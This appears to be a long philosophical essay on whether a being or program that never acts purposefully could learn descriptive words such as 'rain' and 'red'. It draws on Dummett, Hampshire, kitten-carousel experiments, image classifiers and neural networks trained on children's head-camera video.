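# Language without agency: whether a system that cannot act purposefully could learn to describe what it perceives

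## The question and the terms it depends on

Descriptive language is language used to say how things are. Descriptions such as "It is raining" and "the door is red" can be true or false, unlike orders, requests and questions. People normally speak on purpose, and children normally learn to speak while doing other things, such as reaching, pointing and demanding more. The question of language without agency is whether a being that never acts on a purpose could still learn descriptive words and apply them to what it perceives. The answer matters to theories of meaning. It also bears on language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next, because it is doubtful whether they have goals of their own.

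An imaginary being stands rooted at the edge of a field. It sees, hears and remembers well, but it never moves, not even to shift its gaze, and never tries to achieve anything. For years, farmers working beside it say "rain" when rain falls and call the barn door, the tractor and the ripe apples "red". Letters can form on a patch of the being's bark, as involuntarily as a blush. One day the patch shows "rain" as the first drops fall, and from then on it shows the word whenever it rains and at no other time. Does the being now use the word correctly?

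A living tree is a poor model for the imagined being, which may have the perception that real trees lack but not the goal-directedness that they have. *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* defends the view in its title on the ground that nothing in a plant's sensing presents an object as distinct from the plant. Whether plants are agents is also disputed. Biologists explain the behaviour of organisms by a capacity to react to change in goal-driven ways, and Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether such agency is real or a useful fiction in bacteria and plants. The story stipulates that the being can see and hear, but whether it could perceive is open to challenge too. The paper on plants explains an object's distinctness partly by the fact that one can drop it or approach it, so a being that had never dropped or approached anything might not perceive in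 that sense.

### Acquiring, understanding and using a word

The verb "use" covers three separate questions. The first, about acquisition, is whether something in the being could come to link "rain" with rain. The second, about understanding, is whether the being would grasp what the word means or merely carry the link. The third is whether the letters on the bark would count as using language or only as a display, like the level in a rain gauge.

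Whether a being could learn a language and whether it could understand one can have different answers. In *Language without communication intention*, Galen Strawson (2018) imagines beings that speak involuntarily. He sets aside how they came to have their words because he is concerned with whether they have a language that they understand. A being assembled last night with the farmers' vocabulary already in its memory would not have learned those words, but it is not obvious that it would understand them any less.

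According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, the British philosopher Michael Dummett held that understanding a sentence means being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. By that standard the rooted being is well placed to understand "it is raining", since rain falls on its leaves. Recognising this evidence need not be an action. Strawson makes the corresponding point about people, that nobody understands a sentence intentionally and an English speaker who hears an English sentence cannot help understanding it. A critic will still ask why the being's response counts as recognising rain, when a rain gauge responds to rain too.

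Action matters more directly to whether the being uses language. Keiser (2022), in *Language without information exchange*, grounds language in speakers' use of utterances to direct attention. If that is right, the letters on the bark are not a use of language, however much the being understands, because it is not directing anyone's attention with them. The word "rain" might still have its ordinary meaning there, since the farmers gave it that meaning through what they did, and the being could perhaps borrow it from them.

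### What language requires and how humans come by it

Agency might always accompany language learning in humans, and even help cause it, without being part of what describing is. Breathing also accompanies all human language learning, and nobody concludes that it is part of meaning something. Alternatively, agency might be an essential part of describing, in which case a describer without agency would be a contradiction.

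Strawson draws this distinction for communication intentions, a narrower topic than agency. A communication intention is a speaker's intention to get something across to a hearer by having that very intention recognised. Strawson allows that a grasp of such intentions may play a deep part in how humans ordinarily develop the ability to hear sounds as sentences, but he denies that it is "essentially constitutive" of that ability. Agency as a whole could likewise play a deep part in how humans learn language without being essential to the ability, and the two claims need different evidence. Studies of infants could show that acting speeds up word learning, or even that no human child learns words without it, but they could not show that acting is necessary for every possible learner. A single coherent example of a learner that doesn't act would be enough to refute that stronger claim, which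 is why the literature describes so many implausible beings.

Strawson defends the practice on the grounds that anyone who alleges an unbreakable connection between two concepts is making a claim about everything logically possible, so any logically possible case is a fair test of it. He also concedes that it is sometimes hard to know what to make of strange cases. That concession deserves some weight, because anyone who pictures the rooted being learned "rain" partly by running indoors from it, and can easily attribute more to the being than the description does. Even if the case is coherent, it doesn't follow that any physical system could reach that state by learning.

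### Grades of agency

How much "never does anything" rules out depends on what counts as doing something. In the broadest sense recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent, so agency is virtually everywhere. A falling stone that dents the ground is an agent in this sense, and so is the rooted being, because it casts a shadow. People who ask whether language needs agency don't mean mere movement or causing of this kind.

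Unlike the stone, a heart has a selected function. Evolution favoured hearts because they pump blood, so pumping is what a heart is for, although the heart has no goals of its own. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) points out that a heartbeat adapts to changing conditions in ways that reliably suit the animal's goals, and that one can explain this without assuming that anything in the process represents those goals. A trait can also have a function without adjusting at all. A moth's colouring, for example, has the function of concealing it but does not change with conditions.

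Goal-directed control involves adjustment. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda gives it two marks. Persistence is the ability to reach a goal by holding a course despite disturbances, and plasticity is the ability to reach it by changing course to allow for them. If a system does A to reach a goal G, then, other things being equal, it would have done B if G had required B, and something else if it had had a different goal that called for it. For example, if a gazelle chased by a cheetah had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left. Another example of a forager is the dung beetle in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which takes a ball of dung away from the pile to escape the other beetles.

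The thermostat is harder to classify. If someone opens a window in winter, it keeps the boiler running longer, so it satisfies the counterfactuals within its small range. Fulda still denies that it is an agent, because its designers set its goal, which makes the goal derivative. Daniel Dennett's approach is more permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as holding that ascribing agency and mental states is appropriate when it helps to predict behaviour, and predicting a thermostat by its "aim" works quite well. The two sides can agree on everything the device does and still disagree about whether the goal is its own.

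"Purposeful action" should mean behaviour that a system produces and adjusts because of a goal the system itself has. Agency is the capacity for such action. The beetle acts purposefully, unlike the stone. The heart has a function whether or not it has a goal, but Fulda counts the regulation of blood pressure as purposive and so would put the boundary lower than most people expect.

Intentional action is purposeful action guided by what the agent believes and wants. For example, a person turns on the light because they want to see and believe that the switch works the lamp. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the person also alerts a burglar by doing this, but not intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made intentional action the model for action in general. Many philosophers now think that model is too demanding, since simple organisms seem to act without representing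 anything. Davidson also held that a creature needs linguistic competence to have beliefs and desires. If he is right, intentional action cannot come before language, and those who think language must grow out of intentional action can claim at most that the two emerge together.

The last term is mental action, which means doing something on purpose in thought alone, such as working out a sum or turning one's attention from a door's shape to its colour. Philosophers disagree about how much of mental life this covers. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) examines Strawson's claim that relatively few mental events are actions. Strawson counts acts of will and preparing the mind to receive thoughts as actions, but he holds that we don't intentionally control the judgements and ideas that then arrive.

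Whether the rooted being could learn to describe what it perceives can depend on which grade of agency it lacks. If it lacks only bodily action, it may still direct its attention, rehearse a word, or test one guess about "red" against another. Strawson's Weather Watchers, rooted creatures with beliefs and desires about the local weather, are inert in something like this way. Milligan notes in *Whimsical Desires* that "action", in the sense that concerns Strawson in *Mental Reality*, involves overt public behaviour. If a being of this kind learned to describe things, it would show that language does not require bodily action, but not that language is possible without agency. A being that lacks only intentional action, like a beetle with good hearing, could still approach things and explore them, which would put it in a much better position to learn.

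The severe case is a being with no purposeful action of any kind, bodily or mental. Sights and sounds reach it, links form in it, and letters appear on it. If Strawson is right about how little of human thinking is done on purpose, a being like this could still have more of that thinking than one might suppose. If its states also lacked selected functions, none of them would be *for* registering rain, and it would be harder to say what would make such a state mistaken. A fair test of whether describing needs agency should therefore remove all purposeful action but keep the functions.

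### Dummett's intelligent tree

Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) is mainly about whether it could ever make sense to do something now in order that something else should have happened earlier. Dummett also considers what cause and effect would be to a creature that could observe but not act. He thought the human concept of cause was closely connected with intentional action, so that if one event causes another, it must make sense to bring about the first for the sake of the second. He also thought that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting from cases in which the cause is their own voluntary action. Yet he was "inclined to think" that mere observers, "a kind of intelligent tree", could have some concept of cause, though a different one from ours.

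To show what such trees could find out, he describes a world that runs backwards. A sapling shrinks to an apple pip. An apple forms around the pip out of the soil, rolls along the ground, bounces a few times, then leaps up and attaches to a bough. Trees that watched this would fail to explain the apple's roll by what came before it, and would do better to explain events by what came afterwards. In the actual world, they would do better to explain events by what came before. An observer could therefore discover the direction of causal explanation without ever intervening.

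Huw Price, in *The practical arrow*, reads Dummett as separating a thin notion of causation, which a mere observer could have, from the full notion, which requires experience as an agent. Price adds another observer, the IGNUS, an "information gathering but not utilising system". It can predict what its body will do but has no say in it, like an invisible angel sitting on a Berliner's shoulder. Price says that control "isn't one of its words". The IGNUS can ask what will happen if its body walks across a sandy beach, and it can expect footprints, but it cannot choose the walk in order to make them.

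Dummett was asking about causation, not language. His trees are no evidence that a being without agency could describe anything, because he assumes from the outset that they communicate with one another, and communicating seems to be an action. Price likewise gives his observer words without asking how it learned them. We can still borrow the idea that a concept can have a thin version and a full one. "Red" and "rain" stand for things an onlooker can see. "Heavy" and "fragile" concern what happens when someone lifts or drops a thing, and a being that had only watched others do so might have a thinner grasp of them. Whether a system without agency could learn a word could therefore depend on the word, and "red" and "rain" would be among the easy ones.

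### The parts of describing

The answer could also differ between parts of describing, since a being that describes the weather seems to need five things. It has to sort what it perceives, responding the same way to drizzle and downpour but differently to snow. It has to apply the label "rain", rather than "wet" or "cloud", to what it has sorted. It needs a standard of correctness, without which showing "rain" when a farmer turns on a sprinkler would be just another response, not a mistake. It has to believe that it is raining, which a gauge filling with water does not. And it has to say that it is raining, which means putting the sentence forward as true, something that letters that happen to appear on bark may not do.

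## Sorting what is perceived without acting on it

Sorting is the first part of describing, because using a word requires picking out some difference. A sieve sorts gravel by letting small stones through and holding back large ones. Perceiving things as belonging to kinds seems to involve more than this. Someone who sees a dog as a dog takes it to be an object at some distance that was somewhere else a minute ago and may be about to move. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that only a being that acts could perceive in this way.

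### Hampshire's acting observer

In *Thought and Action* (1959), the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued against a view of perception that he found in the empiricists from Locke to Russell. As Ayer (1959) describes it in *The Heart of Hampshire*, a person receives sense-impressions and works out from them that there are physical objects and other people. On this view the work is purely intellectual, so a disembodied spirit with the same impressions could do it. Ryan (2007) notes in *Stuart Newton Hampshire* that P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, published *Individuals* in the same year, and that both books replaced the spectator of traditional empiricism with an individual who acts in the world.

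Hampshire first claims that nobody can identify a sense-impression without referring to physical objects. A reddish patch, for example, is identified as the patch one gets from looking at a barn door. He concludes that thought has to start from persisting things of various kinds. He also says that an observer must perceive through a body with a definite position in public space and time, because otherwise the perceiver could not be distinguished from the things perceived. Finally, he argues that the observer cannot be passive. "I not only perceive external objects, I also manipulate them," he writes, and he argues that a person's sense of being one continuing thing depends on knowing directly that they cause changes.

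The rooted being satisfies much of this. It has a body, the body is in a place, and the rain lands on it. Only the last step excludes it, and that step has the least support. Ayer admired the scope of Hampshire's *Thought and Action* but thought that Hampshire asserted more than he proved. The book makes action very important to our awareness of the world, but *Perception and Agency* (1978), a paper on whether a purely passive perceiver makes sense, expresses doubt that Hampshire clearly worked out the connection. Even in a tribute to Hampshire, Hacker (2005) finds gaps in the book's account and tries to fill them in Hampshire's spirit.

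One way to fill the gap starts from the fact that a view can change either because something in the scene moves or because the observer does. The door shifts to the left of the scene if someone moves it, but also if the observer turns to the right. An observer who can turn back and recover the old view can tell these cases apart, and so has reason to think that the door stayed where it was. The rooted being never turns, so apart from some swaying in the wind, any change in its view is a change in the field. That makes the field easier to follow, but it also means that the being never encounters the contrast between a change in the world and a change in its own position.

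Hampshire's second reason for tying kinds to action, according to Ayer, was that methods of classification presuppose social interests. Farmers have a word for tractors but none for tractors together with the mud on their wheels, because they drive the tractors and wash off the mud. Such interests may well explain why people have the kinds they have, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses a kind must share the interest behind it. A child can learn to pick out banknotes before wanting to buy anything, and the rooted being could adopt the farmers' kinds in the same way.

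### Knowing what movement would change

The sensorimotor theory, set out in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001), makes the stronger claim that "seeing is a way of acting". O'Regan and Noë reject the idea that the brain produces sight by building an internal picture of the scene, because such a picture would not explain the experience of seeing. On their view, a perceiver has mastered how sensation changes with movement.

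O'Regan and Noë use a straight line as an example. Light receptors are unevenly spread across the retina, and the route from retina to visual cortex distorts the layout further, so the pattern of activity that a line causes in the cortex isn't straight. Eye movements reveal that the line is straight, because the stimulation stays much the same when the gaze slides along the line and changes when the gaze moves across it. Noë (2006) concludes in *Precis of Action in perception* that only a creature with certain bodily skills, such as a basic familiarity with the sensory effects of moving its eyes or hands, could perceive at all.

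If Noë is right, the rooted being is blind, whatever the story stipulates. But his theory requires knowledge of how sensation depends on movement, and a being that moves itself may not be the only kind that could have it. In *To Cognize is to Categorize*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2005) notes that when a person moves, the images of nearby things cross the retina faster than the images of distant things. The same is true for a passenger looking out of a train, who learns from it which trees are near without moving themselves. Even a being that stays put can watch a tractor turn and see how its outline changes from side to front. A passenger lacks only the connection between their own efforts and the changes in view, and an experiment can test whether that connection matters to the development of sight.

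### The kittens in the carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein reported the classic test in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They used ten pairs of kittens and kept eight of the pairs in the dark from birth until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at eight to twelve weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a small carousel inside a drum with vertical stripes. One kitten wore a harness at one end of a pivoted bar and walked about fairly freely, while the other rode in a gondola at the other end. The bar and a chain transferred the walker's turns and circuits to the gondola, so both kittens received similar sequences of views, but only one produced them by walking. Between sessions, both went back to the dark. The other two pairs had earlier spent some hours a day in the light, in holders that stopped them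 from walking.

Held and Hein then ran three main tests. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws in time. They moved an object quickly towards its face to see whether it would blink. They also placed it on a visual cliff, a raised strip with a shallow drop on one side and, on the other, a drop that looked deep but was covered with glass.

After an average of about 30 hours in the carousel, the walkers stretched out their paws and blinked, while the passengers did not. On the cliff, every walker stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 of its trials. The passengers chose between the sides roughly at chance. Held and Hein then let the passengers run free in a lit room for 48 hours, after which they behaved normally on the cliff and in the paw test.

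The experiment gives good evidence that kittens need self-produced movement, or at least benefit greatly from it, to guide their bodies by sight. The paw result is not surprising, because a kitten has to match how far away a surface looks with how far its leg extends to reach at the right moment, and a kitten that has never watched itself reach has had no chance to learn this. The cliff result is harder to interpret. The passengers may not have seen the difference in depth, or they may have seen it without connecting it to where they put their feet. Their quick recovery fits either explanation.

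Held and Hein did not test whether the passengers could sort what they saw. The passengers' pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they were not simply blind, and they might have been able to tell stripes from spots. This would have been awkward to test, because a kitten usually shows that it can tell two patterns apart by walking to one of them, and the passengers were bad at walking by sight. They also still had agency, since the experiment removed only one of many kinds of action. They could turn their heads and shift their paws inside the gondola, and they presumably wanted to get out of it.

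### Perception under paralysis

People who cannot move can still see and recognise things. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a purified form of curare while they kept him breathing artificially. *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine* reports that he stayed conscious throughout and could afterwards describe what had gone on around him. Perceiving therefore cannot consist in moving at the time.

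Smith's case doesn't refute Noë's version of the sensorimotor theory, because that version requires a skill, and Smith had decades of practice. Later work on paralysis even gives the theory some support. *Paralysis of the Awake Human* (Stevens and colleagues, 1976) reports that when paralysed volunteers tried to shift their gaze, the scene seemed to them to change position, although their eyes had not moved. The effort alone had altered what they saw. This result also shows why a paralysed adult is a poor stand-in for the rooted being in its severe form. Paralysis prevents bodily action, but a paralysed person can still try, attend and want, which is enough for agency.

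Sleep removes more of a person's agency. Kouider and colleagues, in *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain* (2014), asked people to sort spoken words into animals and objects by pressing a button with one hand or the other, and let them doze off during the task. Once asleep, they stopped pressing, but scalp recordings still showed the brain preparing to move the correct hand, even for words that had not been played while they were awake. They were plainly not deciding anything about the words, so some human sorting can happen without deliberate effort. However, they had taken on the task before they fell asleep, and had learned the difference between animals and objects long before that. There is no human case of sorting by someone who has never had agency.

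### Harnad on doing the right thing

Harnad holds that all of our categories consist in ways we behave differently towards different kinds of things, such as eating some and fleeing from others. To categorise is to do "the right thing with the right kind of thing", as Harnad writes on his course page. *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* gives the example of someone learning which mushrooms are edible. The learner samples edible and inedible mushrooms, tries to label them correctly, and gets feedback, such as illness from a poisonous one.

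Harnad treats a category as a pattern of doing, so whether the rooted being can have categories depends on what counts as doing. His list includes eating and fleeing, but also describing things through language, for example as prime numbers. The right thing to do with a prime number is mostly to call it prime, so labelling is one of the ways of behaving that make up a category. If letters forming on bark are also a way of behaving, the rooted being can categorise under Harnad's account.

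Defining "doing" as purposeful action, so that involuntary letters don't count, rules the being out by definition without explaining why sorting should need a purpose. The mushroom example suggests that purpose matters because actions have consequences and consequences correct mistakes, so a learner that tries nothing would get no feedback. But a system that isn't trying to do anything can also get feedback, and the simplest example is an ordinary piece of software.

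### A classifier that never acts

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs one of a fixed set of labels. It computes the label using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the program processes photographs that people have already labelled. For each one, a procedure measures how far the output was from the given label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the program can label photographs it was not trained on. It never picks a photograph or moves a camera to get a better look.

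For each photograph, the classifier first computes a score for every label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

probability of label i = e^(score i) ÷ (sum of e^(score j) over all labels j)

Suppose the scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The powers are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to about 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, and the program outputs "cat". If the photograph showed a cat, a standard training step would raise the cat score in proportion to the shortfall, 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and lower the other two in proportion to 0.24 and 0.09.

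The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a label that scores one point higher than another is always e times as probable. The probabilities for cat, dog and fox must also add up to 1, even when the photograph shows a teapot. Harnad thinks that human categories depend on alternatives too. His answer to whether something is an edible mushroom is "Compared to what?", because the things a person might confuse with edible mushrooms differ between Tbilisi and Atlanta.

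Philosophers did not expect passive programs to get this far. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the best-known early critique of artificial intelligence, Dreyfus argued that only embodied beings can recognise patterns the way people do, because we take in the parts of a scene through a bodily anticipation of the whole. For example, a hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if we take the apple for wax and like moisture if we take it for fresh. Dreyfus quoted a researcher, Anthony Oettinger, who said that speech recognisers of the time treated features as coordinates in a many-dimensional space and used planes to mark off a block for each sound. This worked well for between 20 and 100 sounds, then failed because the blocks became too small and crowded.

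The last stage of a typical image classifier still works as Oettinger described. The boundary between cat and dog, where the two scores are equal, is a flat surface in a space of features. Engineers used to choose the features, but training now finds them, and by the 2010s classifiers were sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Dreyfus could still say that classifiers don't sort as people do, but he was wrong if he thought that sorting on this scale required a body.

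There is better evidence that classifiers sort differently from people. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while the networks mostly output "elephant". The networks had learned to sort textures that usually go with animals. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained a network on pictures whose textures they had scrambled, it came to rely much more on shape. The change required different pictures but no action by the network, which suggests that the bias came from the original training pictures rather than from never having handled a cat.

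### Classifying, or only responding differently

A sceptic will say that the classifier merely responds to different inputs in reliably different ways. Iron does that too, since it rusts in damp air and not in dry air, but nobody thinks iron classifies air as damp or dry.

Two things separate the classifier from the nail. Photographs of cats have no simple physical property in common that photographs of dogs lack. They differ from one another in colour, angle, size and light, and a program that gives them all the same label, including ones outside its training set, has picked up something much closer to a kind than dampness is. The classifier also has its responses because training favoured them for matching the labels. In the terms used for hearts and moths, telling cats from dogs is the selected function of its weights, and rusting has no function. (Whether a function is enough to make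 a label *wrong*, and not just unwelcome, is a separate problem.)

Harnad similarly defines categorising as a systematic difference in how an autonomous, adaptive sensorimotor system interacts with its world, which excludes the wind piling up sand. A classifier in training is adaptive, because its responses change with what it receives. Its autonomy is doubtful, because people choose its pictures and labels. But that doubt concerns who set up the sorting, and it would apply equally to a child who learned only the categories that adults chose to teach.

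So outputting a label can count as doing the right thing, provided that "right" means matching a kind that training has fitted the system to track, and "doing" doesn't already mean acting for a purpose. In this sense, sorting doesn't require agency. The classifier is a real example of a system that has learned to sort. It is much less clear that the classifier *perceives* anything, since nobody has shown that there is any way a cat looks to it. The rooted being differs here only because its ability to perceive is part of the story.

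### Places, and things out of sight

A classifier outputs "dog" without giving the dog's location. More elaborate programs draw a box around the dog, but the box only gives a position in the picture, and the program has no position of its own from which the dog is near or far. Campbell (1994), in *Objects and Objectivity*, describes how an animal can do more than this with very little thought. As it forages, it uses its own movements to keep track of the direction and distance to its nest. It doesn't need an idea of itself to do this, because its location is reflected in where it has to look and which way it has to go. The rooted being also perceives the field from a particular place, but it never has to look or go anywhere, so it may be no more than a place from which there is a view, like a fixed camera.

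In *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times*, a reply to Campbell, Brewer (1994) distinguishes having a map from using it to get around. His knowledge of Oxford's layout helps him walk home by way of the supermarket, and also helps him work out which of several people walking to the same building will get there first. Someone might be able to make such predictions without being able to use the map to find their own way. Brewer suggests that this could be true of some patients with neglect, a condition in which brain damage makes people ignore one side of their surroundings. The rooted being might likewise have a map of the field that it never uses for travel, and expect the tractor to reach the gate before the dog does. But the patients made their maps while they could still walk about normally, so their case would show only that a map can outlast its practical use. The rooted being would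 have to form its map without ever having had that use for it.

Such a system may also lack the idea of something that exists while nobody perceives it. Campbell contrasts a physical object with a patch of light on a wall. The patch's condition depends only on what the lamp is doing now, while a car may have a dent from last week's collision. He notes that an animal can steer by landmarks without treating them as either sort of thing. Rats swimming through cloudy water to a hidden platform navigate by comparing their distances from the cues around the pool, and stable patches of light would serve them just as well. The things an animal eats or feeds are different, because it expects what it does to them to have lasting effects. A lecture in the Gifford Archives goes further, arguing that what the senses present might exist independently but a mere spectator could have no evidence that it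 does, while the case is different for an agent.

The rooted being does have some evidence that an object it sees twice is the same one. Suppose it sees a muddy tractor with a bent exhaust go behind the barn, and soon afterwards a muddy tractor with a bent exhaust comes out at the other side. The best explanation is that one tractor was there all along. Campbell calls this common-cause reasoning, and it requires observation and memory but no action. The rooted being would learn more slowly and settle fewer doubts than a walker, because it has to wait while a walker could go round the barn and check. A simple image classifier can't reason this way at all, because it processes each photograph separately and keeps nothing from one to the next.

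How much this matters depends on the sentence. P. F. Strawson used "it is raining" as an example of feature-placing, his term for reporting that a feature is present without picking out a particular thing that has it. A being that could only sort what was in front of it might be able to make such reports. "The door is red" may require more, because it is about a particular door that was also there last night, when it was too dark to see.

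## Learning which word goes with which thing

A being that can sort red things from green things still has to learn which of them people call "red". Hearing the word once while looking at a red barn door isn't enough, because the door is also wooden, large and shut, and the speaker may have meant the tractor beside it. The simplest way to choose between these meanings is to wait to hear the word in other situations.

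### Counting words and things

In cross-situational learning, a learner works out what a word means by comparing the situations in which people say it. The simplest learner of this kind only counts how often each word occurs with each thing. Suppose it sees a ball and a cup in one scene, a ball and a dog in a second, and a cup and a dog in a third. In each scene, someone names both things without indicating which name belongs to which.

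The learner hears "ball" in the first two scenes. A ball is there both times, a cup once and a dog once. Dividing each count by the total of four gives estimates of 0.5 for the ball, 0.25 for the cup and 0.25 for the dog. The ball and the cup were tied after the first scene, and the second scene broke the tie. The same method gives the right answers for "cup" and "dog". The learner hasn't pointed at anything, asked anything or chosen which scenes to see.

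For this method to work, the learner has to treat the balls in the two scenes as the same kind of thing. It also needs a way to deal with things that are always present. If all three scenes have a floor, the floor is present both times the learner hears "ball", just as the ball is. The learner can break this tie by also counting the scenes in which nobody says the word. People say "ball" in both scenes that contain a ball, but in only two of the three that contain a floor.

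If the ball and the cup always appear together, counting how often each word accompanies each thing can't show which word means the ball. A child can carry the ball to another room and see what people call it there, but the rooted being has to wait until somebody else moves the ball. Being able to act would therefore speed up its learning, and might be its only way to learn certain words if nobody else ever separated the things they name.

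Human infants can learn in roughly this way. In 2008 the psychologists Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed 12- and 14-month-olds two pictures at a time while a recording played two made-up words. No single trial revealed which word went with which picture. After about four minutes, the infants tended to look longer at the correct picture when they heard a word. They could choose where to look, so they weren't passive in the severe sense, but they couldn't affect which pictures and words were presented together.

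Psychologists disagree about whether people keep such counts. Some think a learner instead makes one guess about a word's meaning, keeps it while it fits, and replaces it when it fails. Adults sometimes do this on purpose, but the process doesn't itself require agency, because a program can store one pairing and replace it after a mismatch without trying to find anything out.

### A network trained on one child's video

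Early computer models of cross-situational learning used short lists of words and of the objects present instead of real scenes. Critics objected that the lists left out the clutter that makes the problem hard for a child. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent answer to this objection in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, published in *Science*. They trained a neural network on recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video they used, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things that adults said to the child.

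The network has two parts. One turns a frame into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns an utterance into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the network so that a frame and an utterance from the same moment get similar vectors, while frames and utterances from different moments get dissimilar ones. Researchers call this a contrastive objective. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give it as a formula. For a batch of frames with vectors v and utterances with vectors u, the loss for frame i is:

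loss for frame i = −log [ e^(v_i · u_i ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of e^(v_i · u_j ÷ τ) over all utterances j in the batch) ]

The product v_i · u_j measures how similar the two vectors are, and τ is a fixed number, 0.07 in Vong and Lake's models, that controls how much small differences count. The expression in square brackets is the softmax formula that image classifiers use, with the utterances in the batch in place of the fixed labels. Suppose a frame has a similarity of 0.14 to its own utterance, and 0.07 and 0 to the other two in the batch. Dividing by 0.07 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the right utterance gets a probability of about 0.665 and the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. The loss would be zero only if the probability were 1. The full objective averages this loss over all the frames, computes the same average for matching each utterance to the frames, and takes the mean of the two.

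This amounts to cross-situational learning because the network averages the vectors of an utterance's words to get the utterance's vector. Each time someone says "ball", training moves the vector for "ball" a little towards the frame from that moment. Over many sentences, the vector ends up near whatever those frames have in common. Training also moves it away from frames that came with other sentences. This deals with the floor, which is often in view whether or not anyone says "ball", much as counting the occasions when nobody says the word would.

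Vong and colleagues tested the network as psychologists test infants. They gave it a word and four pictures, and took its answer to be the picture whose vector was most similar to the word's. On frames from the child's own recordings, covering 22 categories, it was right 61.6% of the time; guessing would give 25%. A version trained on the same frames and utterances, but with the pairings shuffled, scored 26.7%. This shows that the network had learned from which frames and utterances occurred together, not from either separately.

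The network did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background, where it scored 34.7% over 64 categories and was right more than half the time for only 16 of them. With the child's own frames, it connected "hand" with sand because the adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. This mistake is expected of a learner that counts how often words and things occur together.

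### What later models added

The result from a single child might have reflected an unusually helpful home. Vong and Lake repeated the work with recordings from all three children in the same collection, training a separate network for each. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%, where chance was again 25%. After watching some of the videos, they suggested that the third child's network did worse because his parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view.

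Adults often talk about things the child can't see, as when they say "Let's go to the park" in the kitchen. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined recordings from 19 children, using a model that scores how well a sentence fits a picture. Only about 12.6% of adults' utterances closely matched anything the child's camera was showing at the time, and the rate was about twice as high in some families as in others. A learner that counts therefore gets far more noise than there is in the ball, cup and dog example.

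Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, tested how far counting can go with much more data. They had 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. On a test of 60 common objects, the best network trained on all the video chose the right photograph out of four 81.6% of the time. But its visual part had already been trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Networks that learned to see only from the children's video scored far lower, although they beat chance when they had enough data. Only about a tenth of the frames came with speech about something visible. A network trained on that tenth alone scored 88.8%, better than training on everything.

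Both kinds of visual part could sort the test photographs almost perfectly when that was the whole task. Their performance differed when the network had to learn words from cluttered scenes, in which a ball might be half hidden behind a chair while someone talks about lunch. Being able to sort clean examples is evidently not enough for learning labels in a real home. Frank and colleagues leave open whether the rest of what a learner needs comes from experience or from evolution, but the internet-trained networks did not get it by acting.

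A second worry was that these networks go through their data hundreds of times in random order, while a child lives each day once. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that this made them uninformative about children. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, replied with a network that receives the first child's video once, in the order he lived it. It scored 43.4% on the test of 22 categories, compared with 57.3% for the older method of repeated shuffled training and 27.5%, barely above chance, for a simple single pass. The new network stores a large share of the video and mixes old moments with new ones as it trains, so it is less like a child than "once" suggests. But the rooted being can remember, and the procedure doesn't require the learner to remember on purpose.

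Tracking objects over time also helps a little. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model that picks out candidate objects and tracks them across the frames around an utterance before matching words to them. The model was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than Vong and colleagues' network on a version of the same test.

The results look weaker when the tests go beyond familiar nouns. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of infants' video and tested them on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Both scored near chance. This is consistent with Frank and colleagues' results, since their networks also struggled when they had to learn everything from infants' video. Most of the encouraging evidence from children's video concerns nouns like "ball" and "car", but one of the rooted being's two words is "red", an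 adjective. Frank and colleagues expect verbs to be harder still, because children seem to need the rest of the sentence to learn them.

Frank and colleagues' networks improve gradually as the data grow. Children recognise few of the test words at the age of one, although they have already had more hours of experience than the networks, and then learn very fast during their second year. So children are probably doing something that the networks aren't. This may involve action, since children get much better at walking, pointing and following other people's attention in their second year, but they also get better at many other things.

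### Whose actions produced the data

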